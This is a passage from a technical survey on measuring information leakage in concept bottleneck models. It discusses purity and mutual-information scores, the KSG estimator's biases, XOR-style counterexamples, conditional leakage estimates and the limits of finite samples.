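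Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract a baseline for how well the true concepts predict each other, so it rises when the concepts are correlated in the data. It can also rise when the concepts are independent and the layer is clean. If a unit's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exceed 0.5 exactly when its concept is true, the unit's correlation with the concept is only 0.87. At thresholds above 0.87, the unit falls outside its own niche, and the network uses it to predict the concept perfectly. If all units behave this way, the NIS is 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 1 ≈ 0.57 without leakage. Parisini and colleagues consider the NIS unsuitable for measuring leakage because it tended to fall as leakage rose in the models they compared.

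### How the scores performed on known leaks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first tried both scores on their hand-built code with 16 slices. From the clean version to the leaking one, the OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the NIS from 66.3% to 72.4%. Both changes were statistically significant over five repetitions (p = 0.00007 and p = 0.003), but the NIS detected only a small part of the code. True concepts in this dataset correlate with each other at about 0.16, so the other four units are available to the network at roughly 84% of thresholds. If the network had fully decoded those units, the NIS would have been about 92%.

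The experiment also shows that an estimator's settings can hide a leak. The mutual information gap, one of the standard scores that did not change, used a histogram with 20 bins. For values from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, as wide as the range that held all 16 slices, so the histogram put the whole code into a single bin.

Results on trained models were less clear-cut. Jointly trained CBMs that passed logits to the head generally had higher scores than those that passed probabilities, although the NIS did not show this difference on one of the image datasets. Since a logit and its probability carry the same information, the difference must come from the information the units gained in training or from how easily a small probe could use it. In another experiment, reducing the size of either the encoder or the head raised the OIS, more sharply for the encoder. But concept accuracy also fell,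 which alone raises the OIS, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from leakage.

Both scores were also higher for the model trained on shapes with class-specific background colours, which supports the conjecture that its concept values encoded the colour. The scores could reflect this because the class in that dataset is computed from the named concepts, so the colour carries information about those concepts. A background cue unrelated to any named concept would not raise the scores.

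Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what happens when someone corrects a concept value. They compared two CBMs with similar task and concept accuracy on the shapes images, one using probabilities and the other using logits. The logit model had the higher OIS and NIS. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the probability model's task accuracy and sharply reduced the logit model's. Because a logit has no natural value for "true" or "false", they had used the 95th percentile of the unit's outputs for "true" and the 5th for "false". To check that this choice had not caused the drop in accuracy, they compared two logit models with heads of different sizes. Corrections helped the model with the larger head and harmed the one with the smaller head, which again had the higher scores. The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only two pairs of models.

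### Whitened concepts that pass every check

In a comparison of several kinds of concept model, CBMs had the lowest OIS. Concept whitening did much worse, with scores as high as or higher than those of methods that use no concept labels. This is surprising because whitening was designed to keep concepts apart. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) introduced the method, which replaces a normalisation layer inside an image network with a new module. The module removes the correlations between the layer's dimensions, which are often close to 1 in an ordinary network, and rotates the layer so that examples of each concept produce their largest values along one chosen dimension.

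Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with the concepts "is 1" and "is 2", and left "is 3" without a dimension of its own. They applied the three checks from the original paper: whether the dimensions were less correlated, whether each aligned dimension predicted its concept with a higher AUC, and whether examples of different concepts had become less similar. Most training runs reached a high AUC for only one of the two concepts, so missing information may account for some of whitening's high OIS. The researchers chose a run that had reached AUCs above 0.9 for both concepts and passed all three checks.

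They then trained a small convolutional network to predict each concept from a single dimension of the layer. It predicted any of the three concepts from any dimension with over 95% accuracy. Each concept covers one digit in six, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The gain is therefore smaller than it first appears, but still far more than a pure dimension would allow.

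The checks missed this for two reasons. First, each dimension of a whitened layer is a map of values across the image, but the AUC check reduces that map to one number. Two maps with the same average can have very different patterns, and a network that receives the whole map can use the difference. Second, removing correlations removes only linear dependence. In the toy case from the first section, the unit's output has zero correlation with the hidden bit but still determines it completely.

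Whether this leak could affect the model's predictions depends on the head, meaning the layers after the whitening module. In the network that Mahinpei and colleagues used, the head averages each map to a single number and passes the averages to one linear unit, so it could not use most of the spatial detail that the probe used, although a deeper head could. The purity matrix can handle either case because its probes accept a whole map or vector as well as a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found higher impurity when they gave the probes full whitened maps than when they reduced each map to one value.

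### Units that respond to the wrong part of the image

Both scores compare a unit's values with concept labels, but neither measures which part of the image determined those values. The value of a "wing pattern" unit could depend on the bird's head. Margeloiu and colleagues checked for this using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a unit's value. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image of random noise, gradually changes it into the photograph, and adds up how strongly the unit's value responds to each pixel along the way.

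The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and three saliency methods failed to highlight the leg for "leg color". This happened in photographs where the models predicted the concept correctly. It also happened in both independently and jointly trained models, so pressure from the task during training cannot be the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird might reflect a flaw in the method rather than in the unit.

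Changing the image and measuring the response is more direct. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it. Their first test keeps the region of concept j fixed and searches for the change elsewhere in the image that alters the unit's value most. They average the result over the concepts:

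(1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ equals x inside the region of concept j.

This quantity is called locality leakage, but it measures the units' sensitivity to the input, not the surplus information in them. A value of 0 means that changes outside the region don't affect the units, and a value of 1 means that such changes can move every unit from one extreme to the other.

Raman and colleagues used artificial images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were "is square" and "is triangle" for each position. The shapes at different positions were independent, so using other positions could not improve a model's prediction of a concept. Encoders with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept and task accuracy, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for all seven-layer encoders. Deeper encoders still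 had higher leakage when the researchers held the number of parameters constant. Training the encoders to resist such changes still left locality leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

On the two-position images, the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47 for encoders of every depth. Both scores therefore indicated a clean layer, although locality leakage varied widely between the shallowest and deepest encoders. These results are compatible because the OIS and NIS use ordinary images, in which the shape on the right may barely affect the unit for the shape on the left. The search can produce images unlike any in the dataset, and the same unit may respond strongly to the shape on the right in those images even when both scores are low.

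A less drastic test is to black out one part of the image. If a unit uses the right region, its value should change when that region is masked but not when an unrelated one is. The table gives the average change for seven-layer CBMs and for CEMs on the artificial images, the bird photographs and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Model and images | Relevant region masked | Unrelated region masked |
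|---|---|---|
| CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM, artificial shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CEM, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM, everyday scenes | 0.024 | 0.020 |

The CBM on artificial shapes responded almost ten times as strongly to the relevant region as to unrelated ones, even though its locality leakage was 1.000. Its failure in the first test therefore depended on extreme changes to the image. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because their locality leakage was lower, at 0.724, but the masking results for the same images favour the CBM. On the bird images, both models responded about equally to relevant and unrelated regions. For example, covering the tail often left the predicted tail colour unchanged.

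The species-level bird labels probably explain much of this, since an encoder that recognises the species from the head can also give the right label for the tail. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested this explanation on the same photographs with models that score each concept at many places in the image. These models predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head region when given species-level labels, but used the body more evenly when given labels for individual photographs. Labels produced by other models don't avoid the problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that models trained without human concept labels also often use unrelated regions.

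Raman and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error a unit can achieve without using its own concept's region. Suppose the encoder already has the values of some other concepts, s different values of these each occur with probability at least β, and each of those values predicts concept j correctly with probability at least 1 − α. A unit that uses only the other concepts can then predict j with an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s, which is about 8% when α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the other concepts were independent, so the error can exceed this bound when they aren't, as with bird attributes.

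A unit that infers the tail colour from the head but always outputs exactly the value of the tail label carries no surplus information, so an OIS of zero would be correct. The unit would still mislead someone looking at a bird with an unusual tail. Conversely, a unit can use only the wing and still leak the wing's shade through its confidence.

The third test by Raman and colleagues comes closer to measuring leakage. It compares images with the same true value for a concept and records the largest difference in the unit's output. If that difference were zero for every image, the output would depend only on the true concept, and the unit could not leak. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the difference. After training on half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the artificial images with eight positions and 0.14 on both the birds and the everyday scenes. Even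 a difference of 0.06 is large enough to encode other concepts, since the hand-built code encoded four within a range of 0.05.

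## Mutual-information scores for individual concepts

The purity matrix records AUCs, which depend on how well a small probe learns and do not measure amounts of information. Parisini and colleagues compare amounts of information directly, using two scores that quantify the inequalities defining task leakage and inter-concept leakage. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model responds when someone corrects its concept values.

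### What the two scores compare

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for unit i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

and the model's CTL is the average over all k concepts. The difference in brackets is the unit's surplus information about the label, in bits. Dividing by H(y) expresses the surplus as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the label, so tasks with two classes and tasks with 200 share one scale.

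In the running example, I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit, I(c; y) is 0 and H(y) is 1 bit, so the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A unit can reach 1 only if its true concept is unrelated to the label, because the score subtracts any information the true concept carries about the label. On the bird task, where H(y) is about 7.6 bits, an attribute found in half the species legitimately provides 1 bit, so its unit cannot score above 0.87.

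Clipping sets the score to zero for any unit that carries less information about the label than its true concept does. Without clipping, a badly trained unit at −0.2 would cancel a leaking unit at 0.2 in the average. Unlike the OIS, the CTL does not count missing information as impurity.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same kind of entropy-normalised difference to pairs of concepts. As a share of the uncertainty about concept j, the surplus in unit i is

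max(0, [I(ĉ_i; c_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / H(c_j)), for j ≠ i.

If the hidden bit h were a named concept, the leaking unit's score for h would be 1. The choice of entropy in the denominator affects the size of the score but not whether it is zero, and the counterexample below depends only on whether it is zero.

Parisini and colleagues call the scores complementary. A unit that reveals another concept unrelated to the label raises only the ICL, and a unit that reveals an unnamed attribute such as h raises only the CTL. One model therefore clearly leaks more than another if it is higher on one score and at least as high on the other. If each model is higher on one score, the two scores don't give an overall ranking.

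### Estimating the bits from neighbouring points

The running example has only four possible outputs, so a tester could simply count how often each goes with each label. A real unit rarely outputs the same number twice. Sorting the outputs into bins makes counting possible, but wide bins can hide a fine code, as the 20-bin histogram did. The most popular alternative is the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in *Estimating Mutual Information* in 2004. For two continuous variables u and v, it works as follows:

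1. Each of the N examples becomes a point with coordinates u and v.
2. For each point, the estimator finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in u and in v.
3. It counts n_u, the number of other points that lie within that distance in u, whatever their v. It counts n_v in the same way.
4. It averages over all points (written ⟨·⟩) and computes

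Î(u; v) = ψ(m) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_u + 1) + ψ(n_v + 1)⟩.

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square and m = 3. A neighbourhood with three points covers 0.3% of the area, so its side is about 5.5% of the square's. About 55 points therefore fall within its range of u, and about 55 within its range of v. The estimate is ln 3 + ln 1000 − 2 ln 55 ≈ 0, which is correct because u and v are independent. If u and v were related, points close in u would tend to be close in v as well, so both counts would be smaller and the estimate higher.

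A task label is a discrete variable. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) developed a version of the estimator for one discrete and one continuous variable, and *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) gives a more general version that also handles two discrete variables. With a binary label, the method in effect finds the m nearest outputs that share a point's label, then counts how many outputs with any label are at least as close to the point as the farthest of those m.

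This method works well on 1,000 inputs from the running example, with 250 outputs scattered very slightly around each of the four values. Near 0.8 every example has the same label, so the three nearest outputs with that label are also the three nearest overall. Half of all the examples have that label, so the estimate is ln 3 + ln 1000 − ln 3 − ln 500 = ln 2, or 1 bit. If the output did not depend on h, about six outputs, three with each label, would lie within the distance to the third-nearest output with the same label, and the estimate would be zero.

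The estimator's neighbourhoods shrink where data are plentiful, which gives it finer resolution than a fixed histogram. In the hand-built code with 16 slices, for instance, each slice would hold about 30 of 1,000 examples on average, so a point's three nearest neighbours would usually come from its own slice.

### Settings that distort the estimate

The estimator assumes that no two values are identical. Concept probabilities can break this assumption because, in single precision, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds about 17. Kraskov and colleagues warn that repeated values give wrong results and recommend adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to separate them. They also found that the estimator failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took logarithms. Probabilities that pile up near 0 and 1 are skewed too, so a tester may get better estimates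 from logits, which have the same true mutual information.

The entropy of a continuous variable changes when the variable is rescaled. Halving the range of a unit's outputs lowers their entropy by 1 bit, although they carry the same information. An interconcept score with this entropy as its denominator would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, whereas one that used the entropy of a concept label would not.

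*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) explains that the number of neighbours, m, sets the scale at which the estimator detects structure, with a trade-off between bias and variance. Kraskov and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 4 for most purposes. For testing whether two variables are independent, they recommend much larger values, up to about half the number of examples. Large values reduce random error, and in their experiments the systematic error vanished when the variables were independent.

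That second recommendation risks missing leakage. In the 1,000 inputs from the running example, only 250 outputs lie near each value. If m = 300, the neighbourhood of an output near 0.8 must extend to the outputs near 0.2 to include enough examples with the same label, so it also includes all the outputs near 0.9, which have the other label. The average over all points is about −0.14 bits, and clipping raises the score to zero, even though the unit completely determines the label.

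If two units have identical continuous outputs, their mutual information is infinite, but the KSG estimate is only about 8.6 bits with 1,000 examples and m = 3, and it grows as examples are added. *Generalizing Geometric Partition Entropy for the Estimation of Mutual Information* (2024) cites this case as a failure of the estimator. The problem affects variants of the ICL that compare two predicted concepts, but not comparisons with a label, because the true mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy.

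### Why scores for numbers and vectors are not comparable

The KSG formula treats the density of points as constant within each neighbourhood, and the error in this approximation causes the bias. The approximation is good when neighbourhoods are small, but they cannot be small when outputs have many dimensions. If 10,000 outputs spread evenly over a line, a neighbourhood with three points covers 0.03% of the range. If each output is a vector of 16 numbers, as a CEM might use for one concept, a neighbourhood with three points spans about 60% of the range in every dimension. The formula then cannot detect a code that shifts one coordinate by 0.1, because each neighbourhood includes points from both sides of the shift.

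Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the estimator approaches the true value as data increase, under some conditions on how smooth the distribution is. Apart from logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the bias is proportional to

N^(−1/(d_u + d_v)),

where d_u and d_v are the numbers of dimensions. For two single numbers, four times as many examples halve the bound. For a 16-number vector and a single number, halving it takes 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as many. The actual bias may shrink faster than the bound, but nobody can assume that it does for a given layer.

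A CBM and a CEM that both score 0.1 on the same photographs may therefore leak very different amounts. This matters because Parisini and colleagues apply their framework to CEMs, where they also found interconcept leakage. A high score for a vector is still evidence of leakage if known clean vectors of the same length score low, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the layer is clean. Comparing vectors of equal length on equal numbers of examples is safer, although the bias also depends on how the values are distributed.

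### A leak divided between two units

Like the OIS, both scores measure one unit at a time, so even perfect estimates miss a leak that exists only in a combination of units. The two-unit example given for the OIS can be turned into an exact counterexample in which the hidden information is the task label.

Let c₁, c₂ and h be independent fair coin flips, where c₁ and c₂ are the named concepts and the task label is y = h. The photograph also has some unrelated feature r, such as bright or dim lighting, which is another independent fair coin flip. The encoder computes s = r XOR h, which is 1 if r and h differ and 0 if they match. Unit 1 outputs 0.9 or 0.1 when r = 0, and 0.8 or 0.2 when r = 1, with the high value whenever c₁ is true. Unit 2 does the same with s and c₂. When both concepts are true, the outputs are as follows:

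| Hidden bit h (the label) | r | s = r XOR h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Unit 1 depends only on c₁ and r, which are both independent of h, so I(ĉ₁; y) = 0. Unit 2 depends on c₂ and s, where s equals r if h = 0 and the opposite of r if h = 1. Either way s is 1 half the time, so I(ĉ₂; y) = 0 as well, and the CTL is zero.

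The ICL is also zero. Neither r nor s is related to c₁ or c₂, so neither unit contains information about the other's concept. The four combinations of r and s are equally likely, so r and s are independent of each other, and a variant that compares the two outputs directly would also be zero.

Yet the two outputs together determine the label. The head can recover r from the first unit's confidence and s from the second's, and the label is 0 if r and s match and 1 if they differ. Therefore I(ĉ₁, ĉ₂; y) = 1 bit, and all of it is leakage, because the true concepts jointly carry no information about the label. Thresholding the outputs at 0.5 still gives both concepts correctly every time.

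Information theorists call this kind of information synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a decomposition that splits the information two variables carry about a target into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and what only the two together provide. The CTL measures each unit's own part and the shared part, but not the synergy. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates synergy with the same XOR function and notes that the full decomposition becomes impractical beyond a few variables.

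Testing every pair of units would catch this code but not one spread over more units. An encoder could put independent random bits in the confidences of nine units and choose a tenth bit so that the XOR of all ten equals h. Any nine of the units would then carry no information about the label. The bird layer has 6,216 pairs of units and 227,920 triples, so checking larger groups soon becomes impractical. A measure for the whole layer, such as the conditional one that *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes, avoids this search.

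A linear head could not use the XOR code, and networks may seldom learn anything so contrived. But a small change to the "fur" and "tail" example of Havasi and colleagues gives a milder version that a linear head can use. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the encoder's confidence varies with the lighting, so that "tail" takes one of ten equally likely values from 0.85 to 0.94 for both animals. "Fur" is always 0.01 above "tail" for cats and 0.01 below it for dogs, so the difference between the two values always identifies the animal. "Tail" alone gives no information about the animal, and "fur" alone identifies it only at the ends of its range, which amounts to 0.2 bits. The CTL is therefore 0.1, although the layer leaks the entire label.

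### Leaks lost in the average

Averaging over concepts dilutes a leak in a single unit, as the OIS also does. If one of 112 units completely determines the label and the others leak nothing, the CTL is at most 0.009. The dilution is greater for the ICL if the tester averages over all pairs, since 112 concepts form 12,432 ordered pairs.

The average also depends on how many units repeat the same leak. In the three-sign experiment, each true sign gives 0.19 bits about whether at least two signs are positive, and two signs together give 0.5 bits. If both units of the two-concept model fully revealed the missing third sign along with their own, the CTL would be 0.31. If only one did, the CTL would be 0.16, even though the head would receive all three signs in both cases.

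Estimation error makes small averages even harder to interpret. For a clean and accurate unit, the true difference is zero, but the estimate falls above or below zero by chance. Clipping sets the negative estimates to zero, which biases the average upward. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a layer of such units scores about 0.008 on average, almost as much as the layer in which one unit reveals the label.

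The tester can measure this floor by shuffling each unit's outputs among inputs that share the true value of its concept, the same kind of within-group shuffle used for probes. Any score that remains after the shuffle is estimation error. As with the OIS, the largest individual scores are worth listing next to the average.

Errors in the concept labels can also raise the score. Suppose an attribute fully determines a binary label, but annotators recorded it wrongly at random in 10% of cases. The recorded concept then gives only 0.53 bits of information about the label. A unit that learned to predict the real attribute perfectly gives 1 bit and scores 0.47, although it contains no information beyond the attribute it is named after.

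### Leaks that the clipping hides

Within a single unit, a badly learned concept can still offset a leak, and clipping the score then hides this. Suppose a task has four equally likely classes, defined by two independent bits a and b. The named concept is a, which legitimately gives 1 of the label's 2 bits. The unit predicts a correctly only 80% of the time, which reduces that 1 bit to 0.28 bits. Its confidence also reveals b with 90% accuracy, independently of its errors about a, which adds 0.53 bits of leakage. The total is 0.81 bits, still below the legitimate 1 bit.

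The total is 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit from the true concept. The normalised difference is (0.81 − 1) / 2 ≈ −0.10, so the score is zero. Yet a probe could predict b from this unit with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% from the true concept. If the same unit had predicted a perfectly, its total would have been 1.53 bits and its score 0.27. The model that predicts a less accurately therefore appears to leak less, even though both models leak the same amount about b.

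This could distort comparisons between jointly trained models. Lowering the concept weight λ lets the encoder leak more, but it can also make the concepts less accurate, which can hide the added leakage. A tester should report each unit's concept accuracy and unclipped difference along with the score. Neither figure recovers the 0.53 bits. Recovering them requires a measure that conditions on the true concept, such as conditional probing.

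## Estimating the information leaked by the whole layer

Scores for individual concepts miss codes spread over several units, and a badly predicted concept can hide a leak from them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid both problems in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by treating the layer as a single variable and conditioning on all the true concepts at once. They define leakage as

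I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

The first term is the uncertainty about the task label for someone who knows every true concept. The second is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the layer's values.

In the running example, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the XOR code, the per-concept scores were zero, but this also gives 1 bit because the two units together remove all the uncertainty that the true concepts leave. In the four-class example, where clipping hid the leak, it gives the full 0.53 bits.

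### Two classifiers and their log-losses

Nobody knows these entropies for a real dataset, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate each one from a classifier's log-loss, the same average of log₂(1/p) as in conditional probing. The procedure is conditional probing with the task label as the attribute:

1. The tester runs the frozen encoder on labelled examples, stores ĉ, c and y for each, and splits the examples. Makonnen and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
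2. The tester trains a first classifier to predict y from c.
3. The tester trains a second classifier to predict y from c and ĉ together.
4. The tester calibrates both classifiers, so that labels given a probability of 90% turn out to be correct about 90% of the time.
5. The tester computes both log-losses on the test examples and subtracts the second from the first.

Calibration matters because log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier picks the right one of two labels 90% of the time. If it always reports 90% confidence, its log-loss is 0.47 bits. If it picks the same labels but always reports 99%, its log-loss is 0.68 bits. Makonnen and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one number. In this example, dividing by about 2.1 would correct the overconfidence. A single number cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident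 on some inputs and underconfident on others.

### How a weak classifier hides or invents leakage

On new data, a classifier's expected log-loss equals the true entropy plus an error that is never negative. The error is zero only if the classifier outputs the true probabilities. If the two classifiers have errors e₁ and e₂, the expected estimate is

I(y; ĉ | c) + e₁ − e₂.

A weak second classifier therefore hides leakage, and a weak first classifier invents it.

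Logistic regression misses the entire leak in the running example, even when given both the true concept and the unit's output. A lower output means h = 1 when c = 1, but a higher output means h = 1 when c = 0. Logistic regression has only one fixed weight for the output, which can't be negative in one case and positive in the other, so the best fit gives both inputs zero weight. Both log-losses are 1 bit, so the estimated leak is 0 bits, although the true leak is 1 bit.

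The opposite error can occur when the label depends on the concepts in a complicated way. Let the label be 1 if exactly one of two independent concepts is true. The true concepts determine the label, so the layer cannot add anything. But logistic regression on the two concepts does no better than guessing. Now suppose the first unit outputs 0.1 when its concept is false, 0.9 when only its own concept is true, and 0.8 when both are true. The drop from 0.9 to 0.8 marks the one case that a weighted sum of the concepts gets wrong, so logistic regression with the unit's output can predict every label. The estimate is 1 bit and the truth is 0. (The first unit does leak information about the second concept, but the layer contains nothing beyond the two true concepts together.)

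| Example and classifier type | First log-loss | Second log-loss | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit, logistic regression | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden bit, flexible classifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one concept true, logistic regression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one concept true, flexible classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tester should choose the type of classifier for each role separately, picking the one with the lowest log-loss on the validation examples. Expected log-loss can't be below the true entropy, so the lowest is the closest to it. Using the same type in both roles doesn't prevent errors in the estimate. The choice shouldn't be based on training examples, because a classifier can memorise their labels and get a log-loss below the true entropy. The second classifier has more inputs and so more opportunity to memorise, which would look like leakage.

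Even flexible classifiers can miss leaked information. Decision trees usually choose one split at a time, and in the XOR code no single split on either unit improves the prediction. With 112 units to choose from, a tree would find the right pair mostly by luck.

A negative estimate means that the second classifier's training went wrong or that the test sample was too small, because that classifier could always ignore the layer and match the first. A small positive estimate can contain an error of the same size, but with no visible sign of it. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that combining the two classifiers into one estimator might improve the method. Hewitt and colleagues partly do this by giving the first probe a constant in place of the representation, so that both probes have the same number of inputs.

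### Tests on planted leakage

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. Each example starts as 500 or 2,500 random features. A random mixture of the first b features sets the probability that each true concept is present, and the concept's value is drawn at random with that probability. A random mixture of the remaining features forms the leak. The researchers produced the "predicted" concept values without an encoder, by adding the leak and some noise to the concept scores and converting the sums to probabilities. The label is one of five classes and depends on the true concepts and the leak through a small neural network with random weights. As b increases, fewer features remain for the leak, so the estimated leakage should fall.

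The researchers used 30 values of b with 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, and two noise levels. They averaged five runs for each combination. They compared a neural network with one hidden layer, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones).

The estimates fell as b rose in nearly every setting, but the classifiers differed greatly. XGBoost gave the clearest trend and rarely produced negative estimates. The neural network did well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. The random forest often gave negative estimates, and its results barely changed with the amount of planted leakage, especially in small or noisy datasets. Someone who used only the random forest could have reported little leakage at every level.

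Makonnen and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to implementation limits and noise, and say that all of them occurred in the smallest dataset setting. They give that setting as d = 500, but their notation uses d for the number of features and n for the number of examples, so it is unclear which they mean. Estimates were also higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The researchers suggest that a smaller layer has more potential for leakage. Alternatively, a classifier with 400 inputs may be harder to train and so miss more of the leak.

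The experiment checks only whether the estimate moves in the right direction. Makonnen and colleagues did not compare the estimate with the true number of bits, so an estimator that always reported half the leakage would also pass. The planted leak is much cruder than the one in the running example. If the features are independent, centred on zero and have equal variance, with 500 features and b = 100 the leak contributes four times as much variance to each unit as the concept does. Thresholding the units would then give the true concept only about 65% of the time. A real CBM can leak while predicting nearly every concept correctly, and this experiment does not test that case.

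In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also trained joint CBMs with soft concepts on 10,000 artificial examples. The estimated leakage fell as they raised the concept weight λ, as expected, and was lower overall than in the first experiment. They did not test the measure on real data, so it is unknown how well it works with annotation errors, strongly correlated concepts or 200 species with about 59 photographs each.

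### Leaks that the definition excludes

Even a perfect estimate would omit some leaks. The encoder computes ĉ from the input, so the layer can't add more information about the label than the input does:

I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c).

When the concept set is complete, the right-hand side is zero, so the measure is zero whatever the layer contains. Suppose we change the running example so that h is also a named concept, with its own unit that outputs a constant. The true concepts now determine the label, so the conditional measure drops from 1 bit to 0. But the head still predicts every label correctly by recovering h from the confidence of the unit for c. A leak can help the head even when the true concepts would have been enough, because the head never receives them.

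This limitation probably affects the bird dataset, whose concept labels are assigned by species. If no two species have the same list of labels, the true concepts determine the species and the measure is zero. If ten of the 200 species formed five pairs with identical lists, the measure could reach at most 0.05 bits.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are typical in practice, because concept labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. The measure can detect more leakage when the set is incomplete. Makonnen and colleagues propose dividing it by I(y; x | c), which would show the share of the available surplus that the layer contains, but the ratio is undefined for a complete set. A tester who suspects that the set is complete could instead apply the measure to a few units and condition only on those units' concepts. In the modified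 example, this again gives 1 bit for the unit for c.

The measure also excludes information that is irrelevant to the current task. If the running example's label were c instead of h, the measure would be zero, although the unit's output would still reveal h. The information about orientation that Almudévar and colleagues found in a CBM on Shapes3D doesn't increase the measure if it doesn't improve the prediction of the shape. Such information would matter to someone who later trained a new head on the same layer, or who wanted the layer to conceal an attribute such as a patient's sex. To measure it, the tester has to replace y with that attribute.

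### What a finite sample can establish

Test samples are limited, so even two perfect classifiers would leave some sampling error. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a worst-case margin for a classifier whose loss on any example is between 0 and F. With probability 1 − δ, the log-loss on N test examples lies within

F √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

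of its expected value. If the classifier never gives a label a probability below 1 in 1,024, F is 10 bits. With 1,500 test examples (15% of 10,000), the 95% margin is then 0.35 bits. With 75 (15% of 500), it is 1.6 bits, while five equally likely classes have an entropy of only 2.3 bits. Typical errors are smaller than this, but results from the smallest datasets deserve little confidence.

More data shrinks this margin but doesn't show how far the expected log-loss is above the entropy. One good classifier is enough to set an upper limit on an entropy, but a lower limit would require proof that no classifier could do better. McAllester and Stratos point out that subtracting one upper limit from another gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the mutual information.

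It is therefore hard to show that a layer leaks nothing. Leakage cannot exceed H(y | c), which cannot exceed the first classifier's expected log-loss. If that log-loss is 0.1 bits, the leakage is at most 0.1 bits, apart from sampling error. The bound is this low because the true concepts nearly determine the label, and it would hold for any layer. If both classifiers have a log-loss of 3 bits, the leakage could still be as high as 3 bits. When the layer's outputs are continuous, nearly every set of values occurs only once in the sample, so the sample cannot distinguish random labels from labels determined by a sufficiently complicated rule.

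A claim that leakage is large faces a different limit. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that computes a lower limit on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will with probability at least 96% return no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

The proof compares a distribution that has a vast number of rare outcomes with one that has only a few times N² outcomes. In a sample of N from either, probably no rare outcome will appear more than once, so the samples look alike. A safe method must therefore allow for the possibility that the sample came from the second distribution, whose entropy is at most about the logarithm of its number of outcomes.

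The limit is 27 bits for 1,000 examples and 34 bits for 10,000. A bird label has 7.6 bits of entropy, so the theorem still allows a tester to show that a layer leaks the entire label. The practical difficulty is that a weak first classifier can make the estimate include leakage that isn't there. If the same lists of true concepts recur often, the tester can count the labels that go with each list and check H(y | c) without a classifier. The theorem matters more for the information a layer carries about the input, which can be much larger. A tester would need at least 90 trillion examples to guarantee that a layer carries 100 bits without making assumptions about the distribution.

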